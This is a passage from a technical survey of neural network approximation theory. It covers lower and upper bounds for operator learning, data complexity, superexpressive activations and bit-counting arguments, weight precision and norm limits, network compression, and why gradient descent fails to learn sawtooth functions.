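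Liu and Shen (2026), in *Uniform Approximation for Operator Learning on Compact Sets*, give a version with explicit terms. Suppose that recovering the input from its code causes an error of at most δ, that encoding and decoding an exact output causes an error of at most ε_out, and that the network adds at most η after decoding. Let ω(δ) be the largest change in the output when the input changes by at most δ. The total error is then at most

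C·ω(δ) + ε_out + η,

where C measures how much the output's encoder and decoder together can magnify a change. For an operator with Lipschitz constant 1 and C = 1, this is δ + ε_out + η, so an accuracy of ε allows ε/3 for each term.

The first term forces the number of encoded inputs to grow. Suppose an input function has coordinates x₁, x₂, …, with x_j anywhere between 0 and j^(−α). Fourier coefficients of smooth functions shrink in a similar way. Liu and Shen measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any coordinate, so keeping the first m coordinates and setting the rest to zero causes an error of up to (m+1)^(−α). For α = 2, keeping the encoding error within ε/3 requires 17 coordinates at ε = 0.01 and 173 at ε = 10⁻⁴.

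For a fixed number of inputs d, the standard rate ε^(−d/s) is a power of 1/ε. Here d is m, which itself grows like ε^(−1/α), so the rate becomes

ε^(−m/s) = exp(m·ln(1/ε)/s),

which grows faster than any power of 1/ε. For a Lipschitz operator it gives 10³⁴ weights at ε = 0.01 and 10⁶⁹² at ε = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants. The calculation exaggerates, because it treats all coordinates alike even though the 17th varies by only 1/289. It also describes one way of building a network and doesn't rule out a better one.

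### The exponential lower bound

Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, proved that no ReLU network can avoid exponential growth for general operators. They assume that the set K of inputs contains a box like the one above, with α > 1 and possibly scaled down, and that a linear measurement of bounded size can read off each coordinate. Then for every whole number r ≥ 1 and every δ > 0 there is an operator with r derivatives that is hard to approximate. For all sufficiently small ε, a network that approximates it on K to accuracy ε needs at least

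exp(c·ε^(−1/((α+1+δ)r)))

nonzero weights, where c > 0 depends on α, δ and r. The encoder can be any linear map to any finite number of coordinates, and it may change with ε. The bound concerns one fixed operator, so choosing a new architecture for each accuracy doesn't help. The output of this operator is a single number, and operators with functions as outputs are at least as hard in general.

For continuous input functions of d variables with ρ bounded derivatives, K contains such a box for every α above 1 + ρ/d. Conductivities with two bounded derivatives on a plate have d = ρ = 2, so α can be just above 2. The size must then grow at least like exp(c·ε^(−1/3)) for operators with one derivative and exp(c·ε^(−1/6)) for operators with two, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Dividing the error by 8 squares the first bound, and dividing it by 64 squares the second. More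 derivatives of the operator slow the growth, but no finite number reduces it to a power of 1/ε.

The proof uses the earlier result that some function of D inputs with r derivatives needs at least ε^(−γD/r) weights, for a fixed constant γ > 0. The first D coordinates of the box contain a cube of side D^(−α). Squeezing the hard function into this cube multiplies its r-th derivatives by up to about D^((α+1)r). Each derivative contributes a factor of D^α because the cube is narrow, and a factor of D because a small change in the input function can shift all D coordinates at once.

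To keep the derivatives bounded, Lanthaler and Stuart divide the function by D^((α+1)r). Accuracy ε for the reduced function amounts to accuracy D^((α+1)r)·ε for the original one, so the network needs at least about

(D^((α+1)r)·ε)^(−γD/r)

weights. For a fixed D this is only a power of 1/ε, but D is free. Choosing D = (eε)^(−1/((α+1)r)) makes the bracket equal to 1/e, and the bound becomes e^(γD/r), which is exponential in a power of 1/ε. Finally, a weighted sum combines the hard functions for all D into a single operator, much as Yarotsky combined hard functions for different accuracies.

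The theorem directly covers PCA-Net, DeepONet and NOMAD, a variant of DeepONet whose decoder is a network instead of a weighted sum. An FNO needs a separate argument because it computes averages over the whole domain that no finite set of linear measurements captures exactly. On a grid with M points in each direction, an ordinary network can reproduce an FNO with at most on the order of M^(2d) times as many weights. So for the hard operator, either the number of weights or M must grow exponentially, and if M does, even a single evaluation requires exponentially more computation.

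Known constructions for general operators do grow this fast. In *Deep Neural Operator Learning for Probabilistic Models* (2025), the input code has on the order of m = ε^(−d₁(d₂+1)) numbers, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of variables of the input and output functions. The width is of order √m·ε^(−(d₂+1)m). If each function has one variable and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100 encoded numbers and a width of 10²⁰¹. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) covers networks that must represent a family of operators at once. Its upper and lower bounds are both exponential, but the exponent grows faster in the upper bound.

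### Counting bits instead of weights

Lanthaler and Stuart's theorem applies to ReLU networks, and other designs can need far fewer weights. With super-expressive activations, the number of weights needed to approximate Lipschitz operators grows only like a power of 1/ε. The review *Operator Learning* (2024) notes that discontinuous weight selection can also allow fewer weights than the bound requires when the architecture is non-standard and tailored to the target.

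Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, showed that such designs still have to store the information in their weights. Suppose an architecture works for every operator with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1. Whatever the activation, storing all its weights takes at least as many bits as the number of balls of radius 6ε needed to cover K. This is because a Lipschitz operator can take independent values at inputs that are far enough apart, just as a function can have independent bumps in separate cells.

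Covering the box with α = 2 takes 27 balls at ε = 0.01, about 10 million at ε = 0.001, and more than 10²² at ε = 10⁻⁴. At this last accuracy, a network with a million weights would need more than 10¹⁶ bits per weight.

For input functions of d variables with s derivatives in the Sobolev sense, the number of bits grows at least like exp(c·ε^(−d/s)). Averaging the error over random inputs doesn't help much. If the typical size of the j-th coordinate falls no faster than j^(−α), reaching an average error of ε still requires exp(c·ε^(−1/(α+1))) bits. Lanthaler also proved that for FNOs the number of weights itself must grow exponentially, and that this holds for almost every Lipschitz operator in a topological sense, not only for specially constructed ones.

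### Holomorphic operators

The operator for the rod has much more structure than a Lipschitz bound captures. Its formula still makes sense for complex values of a, as long as the real part of a stays positive, and u then depends analytically on a. An operator that extends to complex inputs in this way is called holomorphic. Many differential equations have holomorphic solution operators, including the equation for heat flow in a plate.

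We write the conductivity as a = 1 + y₁ψ₁ + y₂ψ₂ + …, where the ψ_j are fixed functions and each y_j lies between −1 and 1. We assume that the largest values of the |ψ_j| add up to less than 1, so a stays positive. The smaller ψ_j is, the further y_j can move into the complex plane before the real part of a could reach zero. An analytic function of one input takes fewer powers to approximate when this region is larger. For an operator, the output depends only weakly on most coordinates with large j, so a polynomial in the y_j can leave out nearly all the terms that involve them. The number of relevant terms then no longer grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

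In their survey, *A short tour of operator learning theory* (2026), Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen state a 2024 theorem of Adcock, Dexter and Moraga that turns this into a network. Let b_j measure how sensitive the operator is to the j-th coordinate. For the rod, b_j is proportional to the largest value of |ψ_j|. Suppose that the b_j shrink steadily and the sum of b_j^p is finite for some p between 0 and 1. If the encoding and reconstruction errors also fall fast enough, tanh networks can reach a root-mean-square error of ε with depth of order ln(1/ε) and width only slightly above

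ε^(−2p/(2−p)).

If the |ψ_j| shrink like j^(−2), p can be any number above 1/2, and the width grows only slightly faster than ε^(−2/3). The networks approximate orthogonal polynomials in the coordinates and combine them in the last layer. The weights in all the other layers come from a large but finite list. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that the same argument works for ReLU. Christoph Schwab, Jakob Zech and Lukas Herrmann had earlier proved approximation rates for holomorphic operators, and Zech and other co-authors combined these rates with a statistical analysis.

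The lower bounds also don't apply to operators with a Barron representation. As with functions, the neurons can be chosen by random sampling. If the outputs belong to a Hilbert space, Liu and Shen prove a rate of N^(−1/2) for the average error with N neurons, with no explicit dependence on the number of coordinates. *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (2026) proves a rate for a similar class and notes that this rate doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the class excludes most Lipschitz operators. Lanthaler and Stuart's lower bound implies that, with infinitely many inputs, no number of derivatives guarantees a finite Barron norm.

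### Networks that imitate a solution method

An operator does not have to be holomorphic for a network to approximate it efficiently. As in the shortest-path example, a network can carry out the steps of a known algorithm, in this case a numerical method for solving the equation. Lanthaler and colleagues proved that DeepONets whose size grows like a power of 1/ε can approximate the solution operators of four differential equations, including the heat equation with variable conductivity from the start of this section and a conservation law whose solutions can develop jumps. Earlier work had established power-law rates for FNOs in specific settings of Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion.

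Lanthaler and Stuart worked out the bounds for Hamilton–Jacobi equations,

∂u/∂t + H(x, ∇u) = 0,

where H is a given function and the operator maps the initial state u₀ to the solution at a later time. Such an equation can be solved along curves. Start at a point x and record the position x, the slope ∇u₀(x) and the value u₀(x), which are 2d + 1 numbers for functions of d variables. An ordinary differential equation determines how these numbers change over time, and this equation is the same for every u₀. One function of 2d + 1 variables therefore serves all initial states.

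Their design, HJ-Net, uses a ReLU network to approximate this function, applies it at each of many starting points and fits local polynomials to the results. Suppose that u₀ has r ≥ 2 derivatives and H has r + 1. For accuracy ε, HJ-Net takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) starting points, and its network has depth of order ln(1/ε) and at most on the order of

ε^(−(2d+1)/r)·ln(1/ε)

weights. This is Yarotsky's bound for functions of 2d + 1 variables. With d = 2 and r = 10, the number of weights grows like ε^(−1/2), apart from the logarithm, and the number of starting points like ε^(−1/5). Lanthaler and Stuart note that much deeper networks could halve the exponent in the number of weights, as bit extraction does for functions.

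The theorem holds only for short times, while the solution is still smooth. Later the curves can cross, and two of them then assign different values to the same point.

Several results from 2026 follow the same approach. *Neural Network Approximation and Structural Complexity of Semilinear PDEs with Lower Bounds* (2026) covers equations that are linear except for a term that doesn't involve the highest derivatives. A block of the network approximates that term, and separate weights handle the linear part. For an equation whose nonlinear term depends on one variable, *Constructive Universal Approximation* reports an earlier bound with depth of order (ln(1/ε))² and width of order ε^(−1)·(ln(1/ε))².

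*Quantitative approximation theorem of neural operators for the Dirichlet-to-Neumann map* (2026) covers an operator used in electrical imaging. The operator takes the conductivity inside a body and returns the map from voltages on the surface to currents through it. The network runs an iterative method with about two layers per step and uses the square of ReLU as its activation.

| Operator | Depth | Size |
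|---|---|---|
| Holomorphic, with exponent p | ln(1/ε) | width slightly above ε^(−2p/(2−p)) |
| Hamilton–Jacobi, smooth solutions | ln(1/ε) | ε^(−(2d+1)/r)·ln(1/ε) weights |
| Semilinear equations | ln(1/ε) for the block | a fixed power of 1/ε, times a logarithm, for the block |
| Dirichlet-to-Neumann map | ln(1/ε) | constant number of channels per branch |

The last row doesn't bound the total number of weights, because the number of basis functions in each layer is a separate parameter.

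### How much data an operator needs

Training data for an operator consist of pairs of input and output functions, and each pair may take a long simulation to produce. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar (2024), in *Data Complexity Estimates for Operator Learning*, proved that general operators need exponentially many pairs, whatever the learning method. They consider operators with k bounded derivatives and a set of inputs that contains boxes like the one above. Even if we choose the n inputs freely and the outputs contain no noise, the largest error for some operator is at least of order

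(ln n)^(−(α+1)k).

An accuracy of ε therefore takes at least exp(c·ε^(−1/((α+1)k))) pairs, with the same exponent as the bound on weights apart from the small δ.

The reasoning is also similar. If we divide a cube in D coordinates into more than n cells, some cell contains none of the n inputs, so adding a bump there does not change the data. The limit on the derivatives allows the bump a height of order D^(−(α+1)k)·n^(−k/D). If D is proportional to ln n, the second factor is constant and the first gives the bound.

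Kovachki and colleagues obtained a similar bound for the average error. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and the standard deviation of the j-th coordinate falls no faster than j^(−θ), where θ > 1/2. As Brugiapaglia and colleagues state the result, the root-mean-square error with n pairs is then at least of order (1 + ln n)^(−k(θ+3)). For θ = 1 and k = 1, squaring n, for example from a million to a trillion, lowers this bound by a factor of less than 16.

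With n noisy samples of a Lipschitz function of d inputs, the best possible error falls like n^(−1/(d+2)), so for ten inputs, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2025) proved in *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* that for Lipschitz operators, which have infinitely many inputs, the error cannot fall like any fixed power of 1/n, however quickly the later coordinates shrink. If the coordinates shrink exponentially, the paper's upper and lower bounds essentially match. Assuming more derivatives improves the rate only by constants. The bounds are for the logarithm of the error, so a constant factor there corresponds to a power of the error itself, which is consistent with the factor k in the exponents above.

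For holomorphic operators, the theorem of Adcock, Dexter and Moraga also covers learning from data. Without noise, the error after training on n pairs falls like n^(−(1/p − 1/2)), up to logarithms, and no method can do better for this class. At p = 1/2, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the average squared error over the partly fixed networks described above.

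With random noise and fully trainable ReLU networks, the best guarantee is much weaker. Brugiapaglia and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−κ/(2(κ+2))),

apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, where κ increases with the smoothness of the input and output functions. At κ = 4 the error falls like n^(−1/3), so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 4.6. However large κ is, the guarantee never reaches n^(−1/2). It is not known whether this limit is inherent in noisy data or comes from the method of proof.

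Kovachki and colleagues also found a link between network size and data. They considered operators that FNOs can approximate with an error of order m^(−γ) when the depth, the number of channels and the number of Fourier frequencies are at most about m. The solution operators of Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes belong to this class for some γ > 0, in the settings mentioned above. For such operators, the number of pairs needed also grows only like a power of 1/ε. According to Brugiapaglia and colleagues, the best exponent β in an error of order n^(−β) for the whole class satisfies

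γ/(2(γ+8)) ≤ β ≤ 1/2.

At γ = 8, for example, it lies between 1/4 and 1/2. So no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than n^(−1/2) for every operator in the class, even if FNOs can approximate these operators at a very fast rate.

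## Is the number of neurons the right measure of cost?

Most of the bounds so far count neurons or weights and don't limit the number of digits in a weight. For some activation functions, this makes the count almost meaningless, because a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy.

### Networks that never need to grow

Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus constructed the first such activation in 1999. Yarotsky (2021) explains in *Elementary superexpressive activations* that it is smooth, increasing and sigmoidal, but encodes an infinite list of functions. The list can be, for example, the polynomials with rational coefficients, which come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0,1]. The activation joins these functions end to end, and the network shifts its input to the one that fits the target. For several inputs, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem reduces the problem to functions of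 one variable.

These networks are larger than their usual neuron counts suggest. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* points out that Maiorov and Pinkus's count of 9d + 3 and Guliyev and Ismailov's count of 3d + 2 each include only one of many separate first layers. The full counts grow like d². For ten inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus's network has 1,953 neurons instead of 93. Zhang, Shen and Yang later achieved the same property with a simple continuous activation, 11 hidden layers and at most 396d(2d+1) neurons.

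Yarotsky showed that familiar functions are enough, such as sine and arcsine together. Another pair is the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, and any analytic function σ that is not a polynomial. The floor neurons turn the input into a whole number n that identifies its grid cell. The network then takes the fractional part of s·σ(wn) and rescales it to the range of the target. For a suitable w, varying s brings the fractional parts for all the cells arbitrarily close to every possible list of values, so some s gives nearly the right value in every cell at once.

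The complexity now lies in the precision of s. Take a Lipschitz function on [0,1] with values between 0 and 1, and let ε = 0.01. With 100 cells, the variation within a cell takes up half of the permitted error, so each of the 100 values must fall into a window of width 0.01. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, only about one s in 10²⁰⁰ achieves this, so s needs about 200 decimal digits, two for each cell. Yarotsky notes that finding such an s is infeasible in practice even for fairly few cells.

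Requiring integer weights doesn't remove the problem, because an integer can have any number of digits. *Neural networks with superexpressive activations and integer weights* (2021) obtains a similar result for Hölder functions with an integer in place of s.

The smallest possible size is now known. For two or more inputs, *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* proved that d + 1 hidden neurons are enough and d are not. In its construction, d neurons find the cell and one neuron looks up the value, using an activation that contains the digits of every whole number in every base. A simpler activation, which equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and rounds down otherwise, takes d + 3 neurons. The values of the target are the digits of one integer A in base B, and the network recovers digit r as

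⌊A/B^r⌋ − B·⌊A/B^(r+1)⌋.

For A = 2073 in base 10 and r = 1, this is 207 − 10·20 = 7.

Three neurons can thus approximate any Lipschitz function of two inputs to accuracy 0.01, but even the shortest version of the stored integer has about 94,000 bits. It encodes the differences between the function's values at neighbouring points on a 201 by 201 grid, using one base-5 digit for each difference. Tests in exact arithmetic, with integers of up to about ten million bits, confirmed the guaranteed accuracy for six functions.

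With ReLU, tanh or the standard sigmoid as the activation, a network of fixed size cannot approximate every continuous function to arbitrary accuracy. Yarotsky proved that, for a fixed architecture with such activations and one input, the number of sign changes in the output has a limit that doesn't depend on the weights. The network therefore cannot closely approximate a target that changes sign more times than this limit.

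The earlier example of four inputs, two derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁴ shows how differently networks can store the same information. The first three rows follow Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, and all entries omit constants:

| Network | Weights that store the target | Bits in each |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, depth of order ln(1/ε) | 10⁸ | 13 |
| Very deep ReLU | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| ReLU and sine | 1 | 10⁹ |
| Fixed size, d + 1 neurons | 1 | at least 10¹⁶ |

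The last network needs the most bits because it uses a constant value in each cell, which takes no advantage of the second derivative.

### Counting bits

Kolmogorov showed that specifying a function with s derivatives to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) bits. Fewer bits are not enough, as the sums of bumps from the earlier proofs show. If the bumps are slightly higher than ε and each can point up or down, no single network can be within ε of two different patterns.

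Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, and Petersen and Voigtlaender turned this count into a bound on network size. To write a network down, we record the bits of each nonzero weight and the two neurons it connects. With W nonzero weights of b bits each, this takes on the order of

W·(b + log₂ W)

bits. If b is proportional to log(1/ε), then W must be at least of order ε^(−d/s)/ln(1/ε). So with weights of this precision, no network can beat the rate s/d by more than a logarithmic factor. Petersen and Voigtlaender's fixed-depth networks, described earlier, reach this rate with such weights.

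Unlike the VC argument, this one needs no limit on depth and works for every activation with σ(0) = 0. It also covers average errors and targets with jumps. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 on one side of a smooth boundary and 0 on the other. Moving the boundary by a distance δ causes an L² error of order √δ, so an error of ε requires δ to be of order ε². The boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1. If it has smoothness s, describing it to accuracy ε² takes on the order of

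ε^(−2(d−1)/s)

bits. Petersen and Voigtlaender proved that the same number of nonzero weights is enough at fixed depth, and that no smaller order of growth is possible with log(1/ε) bits per weight. For two inputs and s = 2 the number grows like 1/ε, and for ten inputs like ε^(−9).

Bölcskei and colleagues point out that classical approximation theory has the same problem with unlimited information. If a list contains functions arbitrarily close to every target, one entry is always enough, but its position in the list may be enormous. The standard remedy is to restrict an approximation with M terms to the first π(M) entries, where π is a fixed polynomial, so that each position can be stored in O(log M) bits. They imposed a similar restriction on network weights.

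The precision can grow somewhat faster than logarithmically. *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning* (2020) considers weights that each have on the order of (log W)² bits. For W = 1,000, this allows weights up to 10³⁰ in size with 30 decimal places. Storing W such weights takes on the order of W·(log W)² bits, so the best rate remains s/d up to logarithms.

### Quantised weights and floating-point arithmetic

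Real networks often store every weight with the same small number of bits, whatever the target accuracy. If the rest of the computation is exact, this restriction increases the number of weights by at most a logarithmic factor. A chain of neurons can halve a signal repeatedly, so a network can replace a weight of 0.625 by adding half of the signal to an eighth of it. Replacing a weight with k binary digits requires on the order of k low-precision weights, and k is of order log(1/ε) in the constructions that reach the rate s/d.

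*Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) notes that large language models largely keep their capabilities when their weights are rounded to four bits. A fixed architecture with W four-bit weights can represent at most 2^(4W) functions. The class in the four-input example requires about 10⁸ bits, so such a network would need at least 25 million weights, ignoring constants.

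Floating-point arithmetic also rounds intermediate results, and some networks magnify these errors. In the squaring network, each tent doubles the error from the previous layer, but the s-th sawtooth is multiplied by 4^(−s) in the final sum. Rounding errors of size u in the sawtooth values therefore change the output by at most u/2 + u/4 + …, which is less than u. Nothing similar limits the error in bit extraction, where reading a ternary digit triples the error in the remaining digits.

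The two-neuron tanh formula for x³ is also sensitive to rounding, because it divides a small difference by h³. Its error is about h² without rounding, and rounding adds up to about 3u/h², where u is the unit roundoff. The total error bound is smallest when these two terms are equal. It is then about 4·10⁻⁸ in double precision, where u is about 10⁻¹⁶, and about 10⁻³ in single precision.

### Limiting the size of the weights

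Another way to restrict a network is to limit how much its layers can magnify a signal. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, add the absolute values of the weights and bias entering each neuron and take the largest sum in each layer. They multiply these values across all layers, counting any hidden-layer value below 1 as 1, and require the product to be at most K. For activations with slope at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most K.

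For targets with s derivatives and d > 2s, they prove that the error for some target is at least of order

(K²L)^(−s/(d−2s)),

however wide the network is. Yuling Jiao, Yang Wang and Yunfei Yang had proved the same bound for ReLU in 2023. It follows from a limit on how well these networks can match random signs. Choose n points and assign +1 or −1 to each at random. For the network that matches the signs best, the average of sign times output is at most of order K·√(L/n), with no dependence on width. Now place n bumps of height h ~ n^(−s/d) at the points, pointing up or down according to the signs. A network with error at most h/2 on every pattern would have an average of at least h/2, so n^(−s/d) can be at most of order K·√(L/n). Solving for n gives the bound.

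For Lipschitz functions of ten inputs, with ε = 0.01 and ten hidden layers, K must be at least about 3·10⁷, ignoring constants. The target's slope is at most 1, so a network may need layers that could magnify signals far more than the target does.

Maiale and colleagues also state an upper bound. With 2⌈log₂ d⌉ hidden layers, width N and K at least proportional to N, the error is at most

C₁·N^(−s/d) + C₂/K.

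The theorem requires an activation that curves at zero and some ReLU neurons to keep values within range. Without a limit on the weights, ReLU networks of constant depth and width N reach error N^(−2s/d), so their width grows like ε^(−d/(2s)). The theorem allows its norm-constrained network a larger width, which grows like ε^(−d/s). Both networks have the same order of nonzero weights, because the norm-constrained one consists of separate small subnetworks.

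The proof doesn't establish the dependence on K. For accuracy ε, its construction has K of order

ε^(−(⌈log₂ d⌉ + d/s)),

and the final step makes the construction large enough for the accuracy without ensuring that it respects the cap. For ten inputs, two derivatives and ε = 0.01, the stated theorem asks for K of order 10¹⁰, while the construction uses 10¹⁸. Even this figure omits the multiplication of each local polynomial by its bump.

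Limits on magnitude and on precision are closely related. Suppose K, the width and the depth grow no faster than powers of 1/ε, and the activation has slope at most 1. Then a small change in one layer's weights grows by at most a power of 1/ε before it reaches the output, so each weight needs only on the order of log(1/ε) bits. The encoding argument therefore applies, and these networks cannot beat the rate s/d by more than logarithmic factors. Bit extraction exceeds this limit by using enormous values of K. In the earlier example with 100 ternary digits, each of the 100 reading steps uses weights of about 5·10⁴⁷, which makes K larger than 10^4,700.

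Networks of fixed size also need enormous weights if their activation is continuous. According to *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Li and colleagues proved that, for Hölder functions with exponent α and a Hölder continuous activation, the largest weight must be at least exp(c·ε^(−d/α)). With a discontinuous activation, the weights can be long fractions instead of large numbers, but the total number of bits must still grow like ε^(−d/α).

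### Compressing a wide network

A large number of neurons can also overstate what a network contains. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proved that a given deep network with an analytic activation, such as tanh or GELU, has a narrow counterpart of the same depth. The two differ by at most ε on a bounded set of inputs, and every hidden layer of the counterpart has a width of order

(ln(L/ε))^d,

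whatever the original width.

The proof compresses one layer at a time, starting with the last. Each neuron in the layer is an analytic function of the network's input, and the next layer receives weighted sums of these functions. A function of d inputs has (d+k)!/(d!k!) derivatives of order at most k at the origin. By linear algebra, we can keep at most that many neurons and recompute their outgoing weights without changing these derivatives of the sums. Only the higher Taylor terms change, and their size falls geometrically with k, so k needs to grow only like ln(1/ε).

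The theorem does not cover ReLU, and it requires the inputs to lie where the Taylor series converge. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of ε^(−d/s) bits, because its constants depend on the weights of the original network. These constants cannot stay fixed along a sequence of networks that approximates a class of functions with s derivatives ever more closely, since the compressed networks would then contain fewer bits than the bound requires.

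In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five sigmoid networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on a smooth function of two inputs. A median of 28 neurons per layer was enough to keep the mean squared error within 5% of the original, which reduced the number of parameters by a factor of 304. The convergence condition failed in every trial, so the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The number of inputs remains a serious limit, because matching derivatives up to order five can take up to 21 neurons per layer for two inputs, 3,003 for ten and about 3.5 million for fifty.

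### Which rates survive

The rate s/d for functions with s derivatives still holds when the weights have realistic precision, since local polynomials need only on the order of log(1/ε) bits per weight. The polylogarithmic bounds for analytic functions also hold, because the polynomial coefficients grow at most like a power of 1/ε. Barron-type rates for ReLU networks hold as well, because the input weights are normalised and the absolute values of the output weights have a bounded sum.

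Rates between s/d and 2s/d no longer hold if we count bits instead of neurons, because each weight needs a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε. Counting bits also changes how we should interpret the bound (NL)^(−2s/d) for networks of width N and depth L. A narrower, deeper network needs fewer weights for the same accuracy, but doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of digits in each weight, so the network becomes smaller only if we ignore the digits. At constant depth, the weights need only about ln N digits, and the bound remains realistic.

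Mhaskar's networks with one smooth hidden layer also achieve the rate s/d, but the large weights described earlier make them impractical. For one input, four derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁸, the polynomial has degree about 100, ignoring constants, and the bound on the weights is 10⁴⁰⁰, which exceeds the largest double-precision number, about 10³⁰⁸.

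## Do trained networks reach the accuracy the theorems allow?

The bounds so far describe networks with the best possible weights. In practice, gradient descent has to find the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the average error on the training data. Approximation theorems bound only the first of the three sources of error named at the start. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) calls this first source the architecture error and the error from imperfect training the optimisation error.

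*Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) shows that for some continuous targets, no choice of weights attains the infimum of the error, and networks approach it only as a weight tends to minus infinity.

The squaring network shows how large the optimisation error can be. In *Growing axons*, Fokina and Oseledets (2019) trained Yarotsky's architecture for x² from random weights with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample of the data. The error stayed around 0.1, about as large as the maximum error of 1/8 from a single straight line, while Yarotsky's own weights give an error that falls exponentially with depth. Fokina and Oseledets then recovered the exponential decay by building networks one neuron at a time, choosing each new neuron to match the remaining error as closely as possible and recalculating the output weights. Training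 the same kind of network all at once did not recover it, even when they kept the best of 20 random starts.

### How many pieces do trained networks have?

The squaring network relies on exponentially many linear pieces, but networks with random weights have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. A neuron adds a breakpoint wherever its input crosses zero. To add many breakpoints, the input must cross zero repeatedly, which requires steep slopes or a precisely chosen bias. With random weights of the usual size, each neuron adds only a few breakpoints on average.

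The sawtooth also depends on precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of its pieces disappeared.

They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and counted the pieces along lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of neurons, dipped early in training and then rose again, but stayed near its initial value throughout. The networks still classified 95–98% of the test images correctly.

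Digit recognition may not require many pieces. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) chose tasks for which more pieces would help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each to memorise them. The theory predicts about 96 pieces along a line, one per neuron, and the trained networks had only slightly more. Yet each layer can fold an interval into 32 parts, so this architecture can produce 32³ = 32,768 pieces.

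The result was similar when the same architecture memorised random labels for points in the plane, where the theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Training increased the number of regions by a small factor at most, and training failed when there was too much to memorise.

Training can keep exponentially many pieces if it adjusts different parameters. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, let each layer compute a tent whose peak can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and trained the positions of the peaks instead of the weights. The number of pieces then doubles with every layer, wherever the peaks are. If a₁, a₂, … are the positions, the network adds up the sawtooth functions with coefficients that satisfy

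s_{i+1} = s_i·(1 − a_{i+1})·a_{i+2},

which the network needs in order to approach a smooth function as layers are added. With every peak at ½, each coefficient is a quarter of the previous one, as in the squaring network. For convex functions of one input, networks with five hidden layers of four neurons reached errors several orders of magnitude lower than networks of the same size trained from random weights. Milkert and colleagues describe their extension to other functions as preliminary.

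### Why gradient descent cannot learn the sawtooth

The function f_n that alternates between 1 and −1 on 2^n equal subintervals of [0,1] is the sign of a sawtooth function, so a network with about n narrow layers can represent it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient descent makes almost no progress towards it.

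They use the hinge loss, the average of max(0, 1 − f_n·g), where g is the network's output. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. As long as g stays between −1 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w is minus the average of

f_n(x)·∂g/∂w.

At a typical random start, ∂g/∂w changes slowly with x. Suppose its slope is at most K. On two neighbouring intervals of length h = 2^(−n), f_n has opposite signs, so their contributions to the derivative cancel up to at most Kh². There are 1/(2h) such pairs, so the derivative is at most Kh/2 = K·2^(−n−1). For n = 30 and K = 1, this is less than 5·10⁻¹⁰, so the weights barely move. Scaling up the gradient doesn't help in practice, because at larger n the gradient is indistinguishable from zero in finite-precision arithmetic.

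Malach and colleagues' general theorem relates this failure to shallow networks. They say that a class of networks weakly approximates the targets f₁, f₂, … if it can bring the loss down to 1 − 1/q(n) for some polynomial q. This is a low bar, since the network only has to be slightly better than one that always outputs zero. Now suppose that networks with d inputs, two hidden layers and width 2d·A(n)^d cannot bring the loss below 1 − 1/A(n), where A(n) grows faster than any power of n. Then T steps of gradient descent on a deeper network with W weights reduce the loss by at most a constant times

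T²·√W/A(n).

If T and W grow only polynomially in n, this tends to zero faster than any power of 1/n. In the proof, each derivative ∂g/∂w is Lipschitz in x, so a shallow network can approximate it. If any derivative were noticeably correlated with the target, a shallow network would be too.

Malach and colleagues proved that a network of width p with at most √n layers, counting the output layer, has a loss of at least 1 − (4p)^√n/2^n on the sawtooth. For n = 100, the loss of a network with nine hidden layers of 32 neurons is therefore less than one part in a billion lower than the loss from always outputting zero.

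The theorem has several limitations:

- It assumes that every step uses the exact average over all inputs. Stochastic gradient descent is harder to analyse. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that with one example per step it can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm on a suitable network. Proving that it fails would therefore require unproved assumptions, such as those behind cryptography.
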